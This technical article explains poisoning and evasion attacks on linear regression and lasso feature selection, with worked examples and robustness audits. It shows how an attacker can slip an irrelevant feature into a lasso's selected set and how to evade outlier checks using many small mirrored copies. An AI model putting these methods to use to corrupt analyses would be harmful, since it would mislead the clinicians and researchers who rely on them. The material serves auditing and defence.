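# Adversarial attacks on regression and lasso feature selection, and fair regression that withstands them

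## Linear regression, the lasso and what an attacker can change

Linear regression is a statistical method that predicts a number from other numbers. Using records of past cases, it chooses a weight for each recorded quantity so that the weighted sum is as close as possible to the observed outcome. Lenders and insurers use it to estimate risk, and doctors use it to estimate drug doses. Many users care more about the weights than the predictions, because a large weight suggests a quantity matters, a zero suggests it does not, and the sign shows whether the outcome tends to rise or fall as the quantity increases.

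Both uses depend on the data, and the people who supply it sometimes gain from a particular answer. Adversarial machine learning, which studies deliberate interference with models and their data, developed mostly around classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) found only one earlier paper on corrupting the training data of regression models, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018).

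Linear regression predicts a number, the response y, from a set of features. The feature matrix X has one row per data point and one column per feature. The weight on feature i is its coefficient, β_i. The predictions are Xβ, and the residual, r = y − Xβ, is the difference between the responses and the predictions.

### Three fits to the same four patients

Suppose a clinic has recorded how severe a disease is in four patients, along with three features that might explain it: being older, smoking and lacking zinc. The numbers are invented. Each feature is +½ if it applies to the patient and −½ otherwise. Severity is the difference from the average.

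| Patient | Age | Smoking | Zinc deficiency | Severity (response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +½ | +½ | +½ | 4.4 |
| 2 | +½ | −½ | −½ | 1.6 |
| 3 | −½ | +½ | −½ | −2.4 |
| 4 | −½ | −½ | +½ | −3.6 |

The three feature columns are orthonormal, meaning that the squares in each column add up to one and the inner product of any two columns (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is zero. Real data are almost never orthonormal, but with these columns we can compute every fit by hand.

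Least squares chooses the β that minimises ‖y − Xβ‖², the sum of the squared residuals. Its general solution is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. When the columns are orthonormal, XᵀX is the identity matrix, so each coefficient is the inner product of its column with the response, which is their correlation up to scale. This gives ½(4.4 + 1.6 + 2.4 + 3.6) = 6 for age, 2 for smoking and 0.8 for zinc. The fit reproduces the four responses exactly, which is a warning sign of overfitting. The model has three coefficients for only four patients, and the 0.8 on zinc may be only noise.

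The usual remedy is to charge for large coefficients. Ridge regression adds a penalty on their squares and minimises ½‖y − Xβ‖² + ½λ‖β‖₂², where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced a penalty on absolute values instead. The lasso minimises

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. From here on λ means the λ in this formula unless a sentence says otherwise. A further variant, the elastic net, mixes the ridge and lasso penalties. At λ = 1 the clinic's data give:

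| Feature | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Smoking | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Zinc deficiency | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Ridge divides every coefficient by 1 + λ, so it never removes a feature. The lasso takes 1 off each and drops zinc altogether. The features left with non-zero coefficients, here age and smoking, form the support, and an analyst who reports "the factors that the lasso selected" is reporting the support. The lasso is therefore used to choose features as well as to predict. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, list biology, finance and image processing among its uses. In security, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, studied it as a way to pick out the features of a PDF file that indicate malware.

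### When a feature gets in

Why does zinc drop out at exactly zero? Take a fitted lasso and a feature i with coefficient zero, and let x_i be its column. Give the feature a trial coefficient t and leave the others alone. The residual becomes r − t·x_i, and the lasso's objective changes by

λ|t| − t·x_iᵀr + ½t²‖x_i‖².

The penalty adds λ|t| to the objective, and the better fit subtracts t·x_iᵀr. The squared term is never negative. If |x_iᵀr| is at most λ, the subtracted amount cannot exceed the penalty for any t, so the feature's coefficient stays at zero. If |x_iᵀr| is larger than λ, zero is not the best value, because a small t with the same sign as x_iᵀr lowers the objective. The squared term is negligible for such a small t. The entry rule is therefore that an unselected feature stays out as long as the absolute value of its inner product with the residual is at most λ.

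For a selected feature, the objective is smooth around the current coefficient, so its slope there must be zero, which gives x_iᵀr = λ·sign(β_i). This equation for selected features and the inequality for the others are the lasso's optimality conditions, also called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Because the objective is convex, any β that meets them for every feature is a solution. In the clinic's data, the lasso leaves residuals of 1.4, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.6. Their inner products with age and smoking are both exactly 1, which equals λ, and their inner product with zinc is 0.8, which is below λ.

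Orthonormal columns turn these conditions into a formula. Write c_i for x_iᵀy, the inner product with the response. Since no column overlaps with another, x_iᵀr equals c_i − β_i. A non-zero β_i must then be c_i − λ·sign(β_i), and a zero requires |c_i| ≤ λ. In one line,

β_i = sign(c_i) · max(|c_i| − λ, 0).

When the columns don't overlap, the lasso subtracts λ from the size of each correlation and stops at zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding, and *Regression Shrinkage and Selection* notes that Donoho and Johnstone had proposed the same shrinkage for wavelet coefficients. Columns usually do overlap, and then the entry rule still holds but this formula does not. The residual then depends on every selected feature, so anyone who changes one feature's coefficient may move another feature across the entry threshold.

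If a feature's inner product with the residual has absolute value exactly λ, its coefficient may be zero or non-zero, and sometimes both are optimal. In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Ryan Tibshirani (2012) gives an example with five data points and ten features in which two algorithms, run with the same data and λ, return different supports, one with four features and one with three. All solutions make the same predictions, and no two of them give a feature opposite signs. The solution is unique with probability one if the entries of X come from a continuous distribution. This guarantee does not cover tables of yes-or-no features, so a tester who sees the support change between two runs on such a table cannot conclude from that alone that someone altered the data.

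How the squared error is scaled changes every threshold. Apart from *Regression Shrinkage and Selection*, textbooks often drop the ½, which makes the lasso's threshold half the stated penalty, as in *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012). The attack papers also use different scalings. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) ends up with the λ used here, but the penalties in the others need converting. In the table, λ′ is each paper's own penalty and n is the number of data points.

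| Source | Lasso objective | λ in the present scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | (1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + (2λ′/n)‖β‖₁ | λ′ |
| Li and colleagues | ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ′‖β‖₁ | λ′/2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | (1/2n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ′‖β‖₁ | nλ′ |
| Jagielski and colleagues | (1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + λ′‖β‖₁ | nλ′/2 |

If the objective averages the loss over the data, an attacker who adds five points to a hundred also raises the threshold for selecting a feature by five per cent, because the threshold is proportional to nλ′ and λ′ stays fixed as n grows.

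### A drug maker and an irrelevant factor

Deng and colleagues describe an analyst who has records of patients suffering from a disease to different degrees and wants to know which features contribute to its severity. A pharmaceutical institute wants an irrelevant feature on the list because the institute has a medicine to advertise.

Suppose that institute sells a zinc supplement and can alter the severities recorded in the clinic's table. Zinc's inner product with the response is 0.8, below the threshold of 1 for selection. The institute raises the severities of patients 1 and 4 by 0.15 and lowers those of patients 2 and 3 by 0.15. The inner product rises to 1.1, and the lasso now selects zinc with a coefficient of 0.1. The coefficients of age and smoking stay at 5 and 1, because the change is proportional to the zinc column, which is orthogonal to the other two. The severities run from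 −3.6 to 4.4, so a shift of 0.15 would look like rounding or a difference between nurses.

No patient's predicted severity changes by more than 0.05. A clinic that checks only its model's prediction error would find nothing wrong, and the published list of factors would include zinc.

### Goal, access, knowledge

The zinc attack depended on several assumptions, and different ones would have given a different attack. Xiao and colleagues sort such assumptions by the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, and capability, meaning what the attacker can do to the data. They adapted this scheme from earlier work on classifiers and clustering. For regression, it helps to split capability into the kind of access and the size of the budget, because two attackers with the same access can differ greatly in how much they can change. A claim that a regression is robust has no definite meaning unless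 the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget are all specified.

An attacker may want to change a single coefficient. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) let the attacker shrink a coefficient so that its feature looks irrelevant, or enlarge it so that the feature looks important. They observe that flipping its sign would reverse the apparent direction of an effect. The attacker may instead want to change the support, as the zinc seller does. In their paper on the lasso, Li and colleagues give the attacker three lists of coefficients (to suppress, to promote and to leave unchanged), with a weight on each entry. The last list helps conceal the attack, since a model in which only one thing has changed attracts less suspicion. Other attackers want to make the predictions bad, or worse for one group than for another, which widens the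 fairness gap.

Two older distinctions apply independently of these. An availability attack ruins the system for everyone, while an integrity attack leaves it working but changes its behavior in one place. For feature selection, Xiao and colleagues count as an availability attack one that forces the selection of the least predictive features, and as an integrity attack one that alters the selection only slightly, so that the attacker can evade the model later. They also allow for privacy violations, which they call very speculative in this setting. An attack is targeted if it aims at particular features and indiscriminate if any feature will do. The zinc seller's attack is a targeted integrity attack.

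What an attacker can change depends on their access. Many attackers can only add data points. This is a natural assumption when a model learns from pooled or crowdsourced records, and adding points need not require a break-in. The data set that Müller and colleagues used, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, came from 59 contributors, so an average contributor supplied about 1.7 per cent of it. They list people who might want to spoil such data, including a malicious doctor, an underpaid carer, a competitor and someone betting on a fall in a company's shares. Other attackers can alter existing responses or features. Li and colleagues study rank-one changes to X, which have the form cdᵀ, a column vector times a row vector. If c has a single non-zero entry, the change affects one data point. If d has a single non-zero entry, it affects one feature, and if both do, it affects one cell of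 the table. A bound on the damage from all rank-one changes therefore covers each of these cases.

An attacker who can add a data point cannot always choose its response. Xiao and colleagues give the example of malware samples that an anti-virus program labels on arrival. The attacker controls the file but has to build it so that the program gives it the desired label. Similarly, an attacker cannot directly set the responses in a regression when they come from a laboratory or a land registry.

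All of that is poisoning, which happens before the fit. A test-time attack changes an input to the fitted model without changing the model itself. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, imagine a surveyor who uses a regression to value two houses that are identical except that one is 1 km from the nearest station and the other is 4 km away. The model values the nearer house at £500,000. The owner of the farther house can get a higher valuation by understating the distance on a form, without needing access to past sales.

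An attacker's knowledge matters most for poisoning. Deng and colleagues define a data-aware attacker as one who sees the training data before choosing the poison, and a data-oblivious attacker as one who knows the learning algorithm and the distribution behind the data but not the sample actually drawn. Formally, the two differ only in whether the poison is chosen before or after the data is drawn. In the clinic's table, a data-aware attacker can see that zinc is 0.2 short of the bar, which a data-oblivious attacker doesn't know. If many irrelevant features are equally likely to end up near the bar by chance, the oblivious attacker has to guess which one to push. Keeping training data secret can therefore be a defence even if the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

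The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers. In Jagielski and colleagues' paper, a black-box attacker lacks the training data and the fitted coefficients but knows the features and the learning algorithm, and can collect substitute data. In Müller and colleagues' paper, a black-box attacker does not even know what kind of regression the victim uses. Xiao and colleagues describe an attacker with substitute data as having "limited knowledge". They recommend using the fully informed attacker as a worst case, since the damage it does is an upper limit on what the others can do.

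Once the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget are fixed, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem. In a poisoning attack, the attacker optimises a function of the fitted coefficients, which are themselves the solution to a minimisation problem on the altered data. Each candidate alteration therefore requires a new fit. Such nested problems are called bi-level problems, and in general they are hard to solve. A test-time attack has no inner problem because the model is already fitted.

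### Why there has to be a budget

Without a limit on the attacker, the question of the worst attack on least squares has a useless answer. Li and colleagues derive what happens when someone adds one point with features x₀ and response y₀ to data whose least-squares coefficients are β₀:

β̂ = β₀ + A x₀ (y₀ − x₀ᵀβ₀) / (1 + x₀ᵀA x₀), with A = (XᵀX)⁻¹.

The bracketed term in the numerator is the difference between the new response and the old fit's prediction. If x₀ stays fixed and y₀ grows, the coefficients change in proportion to this difference, without limit. If the clinic's table gains a fifth patient with a zinc value of 1, zeros elsewhere and a severity of 100, the least-squares coefficient on zinc rises from 0.8 to 50.4. The lasso is no safer, because its penalty takes off a fixed amount however large the new response is. Its coefficient on zinc rises from 0 to 49.9.

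An absurd response is easy to spot, but an attacker can also do damage with extreme features and an ordinary response. If the attacker adds a patient whose age value is 10 and whose severity is 0, exactly average, the least-squares coefficient on age, the strongest in the table, falls from 6 to about 0.06. Such a point has high leverage, meaning the fit has to pass close to it, because its age value multiplies any slope on age by ten. Someone who screened only the responses would see nothing odd. Multiplying a point's features and response by 10 also multiplies its squared residual by 100, so that one large point counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones. This is why Deng and colleagues limit the norm of each added point as well as the number of points.

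Robust statistics measures this weakness by an estimator's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace to move the estimate beyond any bound. According to *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022), it is 1/n, the lowest possible value, whether one minimises squared or absolute residuals. Adding a lasso penalty to the absolute residuals does not help, because a single bad high-leverage point still breaks the fit (*Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (2026) puts its breakdown point against contaminated features at zero). Leaving points out raises the breakdown point to (n − h + 1)/n for a lasso that fits only the h points with the smallest squared residuals, by a theorem in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (2013). With h = 75 out of 100 that is 26 per cent, and with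 nothing left out it is 1/n.

A high breakdown point is still a weak guarantee, because it only rules out unlimited changes to the fit, and the zinc seller had to move one inner product by only a little more than 0.2. For attacks that stay within plausible values, it is more useful to know how far the fit can move for a given budget, usually written η.

The limits on the attacker differ between papers. Li and colleagues bound the ℓ₂ norm of the combined features and response when the attacker adds a single point. When the attacker alters existing data instead, they set separate budgets for the responses (η_y) and the features (η_x), each measured in an ℓ_p norm. Jagielski and colleagues limit how many points the attacker can use and keep every value within the range of the training data. They note that studies rarely let the attacker control more than 20 per cent of the training set, because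 contributors to crowdsourced data or network traffic seldom control a larger share. Müller and colleagues also require the response to be believable, and give a room temperature of −400 °C as an example of an unbelievable value.

The choice of norm is an assumption about which changes are hard for the attacker to make. The zinc seller's alteration, four shifts of 0.15, measures 0.6 in the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), 0.3 in the ℓ₂ norm (the root of the sum of their squares) and 0.15 in the ℓ_∞ norm (the largest single change). A limit of η = 0.2 would therefore stop this attack under ℓ₂ but allow it under ℓ_∞. An attacker who could reach only one patient's record would have to change it by more than 0.4 to get zinc over the threshold, and a single change has the same size in all three norms. Units matter just as much as the norm. If one column holds income in pounds and another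 holds age in decades, a limit of 1 allows a change of one pound in income or ten years in age. A single limit therefore makes sense only once the features are on a common scale.

Plausibility is the main limit on how an attacker can change test inputs. In theory, the owner of the distant house would gain most by claiming that it is right beside the station, but the surveyor would notice. Benfield and colleagues argue that an attacker without this limit produces implausible or even nonsensical data, and that training a model against that attacker prepares it for the wrong opponent. They set a minimum cosine similarity between the true and the stated features. This choice is debatable because cosine similarity compares only directions, so an owner who doubled every figure on the form would score a perfect 1.

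### No boundary to cross

Most of these ideas came from classification, and not all of them fit regression. An attack on a classifier clearly succeeds when the label changes. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) defines an adversarial perturbation for a classifier as a small change to the input that changes the predicted class. For regression, in this case a network that steers a car, it requires the output to move by at least θ, a threshold the tester has to supply. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) gives the reason: "There is no natural margin in regression tasks." This makes the attacker's job simpler in one respect, because the attacker only has to push the output as far as possible, whereas doing the same to a classifier's scores may move an input deeper into the class it already belongs to.

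Nearly every change to an input changes a linear model's prediction, which makes the model harder to test. If any change in the prediction counted as a successful attack, every useful regression would fail. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) therefore treats the problem as one of numerical stability, meaning how far the output moves when the input does. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) follows that view because a formal definition is lacking, and defines the attack as the input within a given distance that moves the output most. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), the attacker instead tries to move predictions to twice the average response, and the score is the remaining distance to that target. Jagielski and colleagues score poisoning by the rise in mean squared error on test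 data. *DTP-Attack* (2026), on software that predicts the paths of road users, counts an attack as successful only when the chosen measure of harm exceeds a threshold.

These scores can disagree, as they did on the warfarin data. Müller and colleagues report both the average error in the predicted dose and the share of patients whose predicted dose lies within 20 per cent of the right one. Under the same attack, the average error rose by 23 per cent for a small neural network and 15 per cent for a support vector regression, but the neural network lost 11 per cent of its acceptable doses and the support vector regression lost 14 per cent. Which model held up better depends on the tolerance, which in this case comes from medicine. Where no such standard exists, a tester should fix the tolerance θ before running the attack, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that suits the result.

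Errors in regression also have no ceiling. A classifier gets a given case right or wrong, and one bad case adds at most one to the count of mistakes. A squared error can be as large as the attacker can make it, so a handful of points can dominate an average over thousands. (The smooth losses that people use to train classifiers can be unbounded too; the difference lies in how they count the final mistakes.)

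The attacker can also change the response, and can do so by small amounts. Poisoning attacks on classifiers typically fix each poisoned point's label at the start, because a label cannot change by a little. Jagielski and colleagues instead let their attacker tune the response of each poisoned point together with its features, and count this among their main improvements on the earlier method. Small changes to the response are also harder for a defender to notice. Someone may catch a healthy patient listed as sick, but a severity of 4.55 in place of 4.4 hardly looks like an error.

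Perhaps the largest practical difference from attacking a classifier is that the coefficients themselves matter. Few people read the weights of an image classifier, but in biology, finance and environmental science the size and sign of a regression coefficient are often the finding itself. An attack can therefore succeed by changing the coefficients without spoiling any predictions. The lasso also has something like a classifier's decision boundary, because a feature is either in the support or out of it, and the entry rule sets the threshold at λ. This gives attacks on feature selection a clear test of success that other attacks on regression lack, though a feature may cross the threshold by very little. In the clinic example, the lasso selected zinc with a coefficient of 0.1, a fiftieth of the one on age, and a tester who also required a minimum coefficient size would have left it out.

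## Finding the largest change to one least-squares coefficient

*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, by Li and colleagues, shows exactly how far one added data point can move a single least-squares coefficient, such as the estimated effect of a drug. The attacker has seen all the data and may add any point whose features and response together have an ℓ₂ norm of at most η. A tester can use the same calculation as an audit, since it gives the lowest and highest values the coefficient can reach for a given budget η.

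### The worst single point

Write β₀ for the coefficients on the clean data, A for (XᵀX)⁻¹ and (x₀, y₀) for the added point. The clean fit satisfies XᵀXβ₀ = Xᵀy, and the new fit satisfies (XᵀX + x₀x₀ᵀ)β̂ = Xᵀy + x₀y₀. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by A gives

β̂ − β₀ = A x₀ (y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂).

The bracket is the new point's residual under the new fit, which we don't know yet. Multiplying both sides by x₀ᵀ and rearranging shows that it equals the residual under the old fit divided by 1 + x₀ᵀAx₀. That gives the update formula from the previous section. If a is the i-th column of A, coefficient i changes by

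(aᵀx₀)(y₀ − β₀ᵀx₀) / (1 + x₀ᵀA x₀).

The numerator multiplies the influence of the new features on coefficient i by the difference between the new response and the old prediction. The attacker wants both factors to be large, but a single budget limits them jointly. The denominator reduces the effect of extreme features, because a high-leverage point moves the fit towards itself, which shrinks its own residual.

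This is not a convex problem, but Li and colleagues found a convex one hidden inside it. Let z be the added point divided by √(1 + x₀ᵀAx₀), with z_x its feature part and z_y its response part. The change becomes (aᵀz_x)(z_y − β₀ᵀz_x), with no denominator, and the budget becomes

z_xᵀ(I + η²A)z_x + z_y² ≤ η²,

which is an ellipsoid. Stretching the axes turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius η. The attacker now needs the extremes over that ball of a product of two linear functions, (p·w)(q·w), where w is the stretched point. Such a product is a quadratic form whose matrix has one positive eigenvalue, one negative eigenvalue and otherwise zeros, so its extremes are ½η²(p·q ± ‖p‖‖q‖). The attacker reaches the upper one by pointing w midway between p and q, and the lower one by pointing it midway between p and −q. Undoing the substitutions gives the lowest and highest values of coefficient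 i, where β_i is its clean value:

β_i + ½η² · [ −aᵀMβ₀ ± √( aᵀMa · (1 + β₀ᵀMβ₀) ) ], with M = (I + η²A)⁻¹.

The calculation needs no starting point or step size and takes about as much computing time as the regression itself. The attacker can also reach every value between the two extremes, so they can make a feature look irrelevant by setting its coefficient to exactly zero whenever the range includes zero. For small budgets, M is close to the identity and the range widens with η², so doubling the budget roughly quadruples the damage. The formula also covers ridge regression if A is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

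As an example, a regression with one feature and no intercept has XᵀX = 100 (as with a hundred data points whose feature values have typical size 1), a clean coefficient of 1, and η² = 29. An attacker who guesses might add the point (x, y) = (2, −5). The old fit predicts 2, so the residual is −7, and the coefficient changes by 0.01 × 2 × (−7) / 1.04 = −0.135, to 0.865. The closed form gives a minimum of 0.7175, which the attacker reaches at about (4.79, −2.46). This changes the coefficient about twice as much with the same budget, most of which is used on the feature, whereas the guess used most of it on the response.

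The attacker can lower this coefficient by 0.28 but raise it by no more than 0.06, to 1.058, because the old fit predicts a large response for a large feature value. A response near zero is already below that prediction, but to exceed it the attacker must first use part of the budget to match it. An audit should therefore report both the lowest and the highest reachable values.

A small coefficient among large ones is more exposed than it looks. In the clinic's table from the previous section the columns are orthonormal, so A is the identity and the range simplifies to

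β_i + ½ · η²/(1 + η²) · [ −β_i ± √(1 + η² + ‖β₀‖²) ].

The formula contains the length of the whole coefficient vector, so age's coefficient of 6 makes zinc's easier to change. At η = 1 the attacker can move zinc's least-squares coefficient from 0.8 down to −1.03 or up to 2.23. The patient who reverses its sign has an age value of 0.61, a smoking value of 0.20, a zinc value of 0.74 and a severity of −0.20. The old fit predicts a severity of 4.6 for this patient, mostly because of age, and the new fit accounts for much of the error by lowering zinc's coefficient. The patient's four values are not extreme, but a real record could have only +½ or −½ in each feature column, and the closed form ignores that restriction.

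Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Konrad and Kuschnig (*Testing Most Influential Sets*, 2025) found that one record in measurements of 1,295 saltmarsh sparrows hid the relation between head length and leg length. Removing it raises the coefficient from 0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.219, with a standard error of 0.029. They suggest that someone may have swapped the two measurements when entering them.

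### Many small copies

The optimal point in the one-feature example has a feature value nearly five times the typical size, so an outlier check would probably catch it. Li and colleagues point out that the attacker can get around such a check by adding K copies of the point, each divided by √K. A least-squares fit depends on the added points only through the sums of xxᵀ and xy, and the K scaled copies contribute the same amount to both sums as the original point. With K = 16, the point (4.79, −2.46) becomes sixteen points at (1.20, −0.61), and the coefficient still falls to 0.7175.

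An intercept complicates this because it is a column of ones, which the attacker cannot shrink. But (−x, −y) contributes the same squares and products as (x, y), so the attacker can place half the copies at one position and half at its mirror image across the data's mean. The intercept's cross-terms then cancel, and the slope moves as before. Mirrored copies also leave the column means unchanged, so a check on those means would not detect them, and a little random noise on each copy would defeat a search for exact duplicates.

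A check that rejects every point with a norm above r therefore gives little protection by itself. An attacker who can add K points just under the limit has a combined budget of at least r√K, and a tester should put that number into the closed form. The attack does require many points, however. Sixteen copies added to a hundred genuine points make up 14 per cent of the table, so a limit on how many records each contributor may supply restricts this attack.

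Li and colleagues tried both versions of the attack on 536 records of Istanbul Stock Exchange returns, predicting them from seven international indexes. With η = 0.2, the attack enlarged the fourth coefficient far more than the best of 10,000 random points of the same norm. In their scatter plots, the single point lay apart from the data, while sixteen copies, each of norm 0.05, lay among the ordinary records. The attack also changed the sixth and seventh coefficients considerably, which an analyst who knew the market might have noticed.

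### Moving one coefficient and holding the rest

An attacker can avoid those side effects by choosing x₀ to be a multiple of the i-th column of XᵀX. By the update formula, the coefficients always move in the direction Ax₀. For this choice of x₀, Ax₀ is zero except in position i, so only the i-th coefficient changes.

The price is a smaller effect. In the clinic's table such a point is a patient with a zinc value and zeros elsewhere, and at η = 1 it can take zinc's coefficient only to 0.19 or 1.01. Reversing the sign at this budget requires disturbing age and smoking as well. (The unrestricted attack above lowers them from 6 and 2 to 4.5 and 1.5.)

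Li and colleagues let the attacker choose a compromise, by minimising

½ · (sum of squared changes in the other coefficients) + ½ w · β̂_i².

A positive weight w pushes the target coefficient towards zero, and a negative one makes it large. This objective is a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials and has no closed-form solution. The same rescaling removes the denominator and leaves a fourth-degree polynomial over a ball. Lasserre's method then minimises this polynomial through a sequence of increasingly tight convex approximations. In the experiments, the second- or third-order approximation always gave the global optimum.

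On the stock-exchange data with η = 1 and w = 1, the method brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others unchanged. With w = −1, it made the fourth coefficient large while the rest barely moved. Projected gradient descent, the usual tool for such problems, did about as well in the best of 100 random starts but much worse on average. In the attack on the sixth coefficient, its average result got worse as the budget grew beyond 0.7. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so a tester who sees the damage fall as the budget rises should suspect the optimiser rather than the regression.

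### Changing the features themselves

Now suppose that the attacker can alter the analyst's existing feature matrix. Li and colleagues study rank-one changes, X̂ = X + cdᵀ, with ‖c‖‖d‖ ≤ η and the responses unchanged. Once the budget η exceeds a certain threshold, the coefficient has no limit.

The singular value decomposition makes this visible. It writes X as a sum of terms σ_j u_j v_jᵀ, where the u_j are orthonormal, the v_j are orthonormal and the singular values σ_j run from the largest, σ₁, down to the smallest, σ_m. The least-squares coefficients are then

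β = Σ_j (u_jᵀy / σ_j) v_j.

Each term has a singular value in its denominator. Subtracting t·u_m v_mᵀ from X is a rank-one change of size t that lowers σ_m to σ_m − t and affects nothing else. The last term then grows by a factor of σ_m/(σ_m − t), which is 2 when t is half of σ_m, 10 when it is 90 per cent and 20 when it is 95 per cent. If u_mᵀy is not zero, the term grows without limit as t approaches σ_m, and so does every coefficient whose entry in v_m is nonzero. Li and colleagues therefore restrict their attack to η < σ_m.

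Below the threshold, the coefficient vector has norm at most ‖y‖/(σ_m − η), because a change of size η can lower the smallest singular value by at most η. This bound is crude, but it holds for changes of any rank, and a tester can compute it in one line.

The smallest singular value is the length of the shortest vector Xv over all weight vectors v of length 1. It is small when some weighted combination of the columns nearly cancels, which means the features are nearly collinear. Take two columns of length 1 whose inner product is 0.99. Their smallest singular value is √(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, and an attacker who moves each column halfway towards the other makes them identical with a total change of exactly 0.1. Least squares then no longer has a unique solution for the two coefficients, and just before the columns become identical, the fit may give one feature an enormous positive coefficient and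 the other an enormous negative one. The clinic's columns have singular values of 1, so there the attacker would need a change as large as an entire column.

Near-collinearity is therefore a warning sign, and a tester should compare σ_m with the size of error that could plausibly enter the table. Recording every feature in units ten times larger makes σ_m ten times smaller. Ridge regression removes the threshold because its coefficient vector is never longer than ‖y‖/(2√λ), however the features are changed.

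Finding the best rank-one change below the threshold is harder than finding the best added point. The objective is a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials in c and d together, but with c fixed it is a ratio of quadratics in d, and vice versa. Li and colleagues therefore alternate between solving for c and solving for d. The objective never gets worse at any step, and they prove that every limit point is a critical point, though not that it is the global optimum. A large change found this way shows that the coefficient is vulnerable, but the method can miss larger changes, so finding only a small one doesn't show that the coefficient is safe.

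On the stock-exchange data, where σ_m was 0.053, they lowered the fourth coefficient with budgets from zero up to that value. Their method beat gradient descent at three step sizes, especially near the threshold, where gradient descent became unstable. They also attacked a regression that predicts the quality of 1,599 red wines, scored from 3 to 8, from eleven chemical measurements. They targeted the coefficient on density, which was very small before the attack, with budgets again going up to the smallest singular value, here that of the training matrix.

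The attacked wine model still fitted its altered training data well but predicted extremely badly on the untouched test set. Clean wines do not share the near-cancellation that the attacker created, so the inflated coefficients turn ordinary differences between wines into large errors. Testing on clean data would therefore expose this attack, but testing on data split off after the alteration might not, because both parts may contain the same change.

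### Auditing by deletion

Replacing one row of X with zeros is also a rank-one change, and in a model without an intercept it has the same effect on the coefficients as deleting the data point. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, built an audit based only on deletion, which measures how few points someone would have to remove to reverse a study's conclusion. The budget is a number of points, so there is no norm to choose and the variables' units don't matter.

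Unlike the closed form, deletion audits also apply when the table may already be poisoned. If an attacker has added k points, deleting those points recovers the honest fit. So if no deletion of k points changes the coefficient by more than some amount, the attacker cannot have changed it by more than that either.

Removing point j, with residual r_j, changes coefficient i by −(aᵀx_j)r_j/(1 − x_jᵀAx_j), which is the formula for adding a point with both signs reversed. Finding the best set of points to remove is harder because there are so many sets. Broderick and colleagues calculate that trying all ways to drop 4 points out of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per fit. They instead ignore the denominator, treat the effects as additive and remove the points whose scores (aᵀx_j)r_j predict the largest change in the desired direction. Then they refit once without those points. If the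 conclusion changes, the refit proves that removing that many points can change it, even though an approximation was used to choose them.

Their most striking case is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on fortnightly business profit was −4.55 dollars, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to +0.4. This change of sign is not alarming by itself, because the original estimate was compatible with zero. But removing 15 households gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a significant result in the opposite direction.

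Small standard errors do not rule this out. By their approximation, removing a share α of the data can shift an estimate by up to √(α(1 − α)) times a noise level that does not shrink as the sample grows. The standard error is that noise level divided by √N, so removing one per cent of 16,500 households can shift an estimate by up to about 13 standard errors. Few data sets come near this limit, but a result five standard errors from zero may still depend on one per cent of the records.

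The approximation can miss small sets of points whose removal would change the coefficient substantially. Points can mask one another, so that removing any one of them has little effect until the others are gone. Hu and colleagues, in *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), examine how greedy selection by influence fails even in linear regression. Huang and colleagues, in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), focus on cases where the audit wrongly labels a result robust, because a single refit is enough to detect a false alarm.

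Ruling out a small damaging set requires a certificate. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees, for a fractional version of the count and only a few features. For some regressions on the Boston Housing data, these algorithms certified that a conclusion would hold after removing more than half the sample. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, used mixed-integer optimisation to find smaller damaging sets than earlier methods, but still faced severe computational limits in ruling out such sets with three or more features.

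*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) went well past that limit. Its two algorithms, ACRE and OHARE, compute bounds that hold for any data set, in time that grows roughly with the square of the number of points. OHARE also handles categorical features, which are difficult because deleting every member of a small category makes XᵀX singular. The table gives five of the paper's fourteen regressions. The "enough" column is the size of a set whose removal reverses the coefficient's sign, and the "needed" column is the certified minimum size of any such set.

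| Regression | Data points | Features | Enough | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures in dictatorships (Nightlights) | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, period 8 | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, period 9 | 3,769 | 18 | 21 | 17 |
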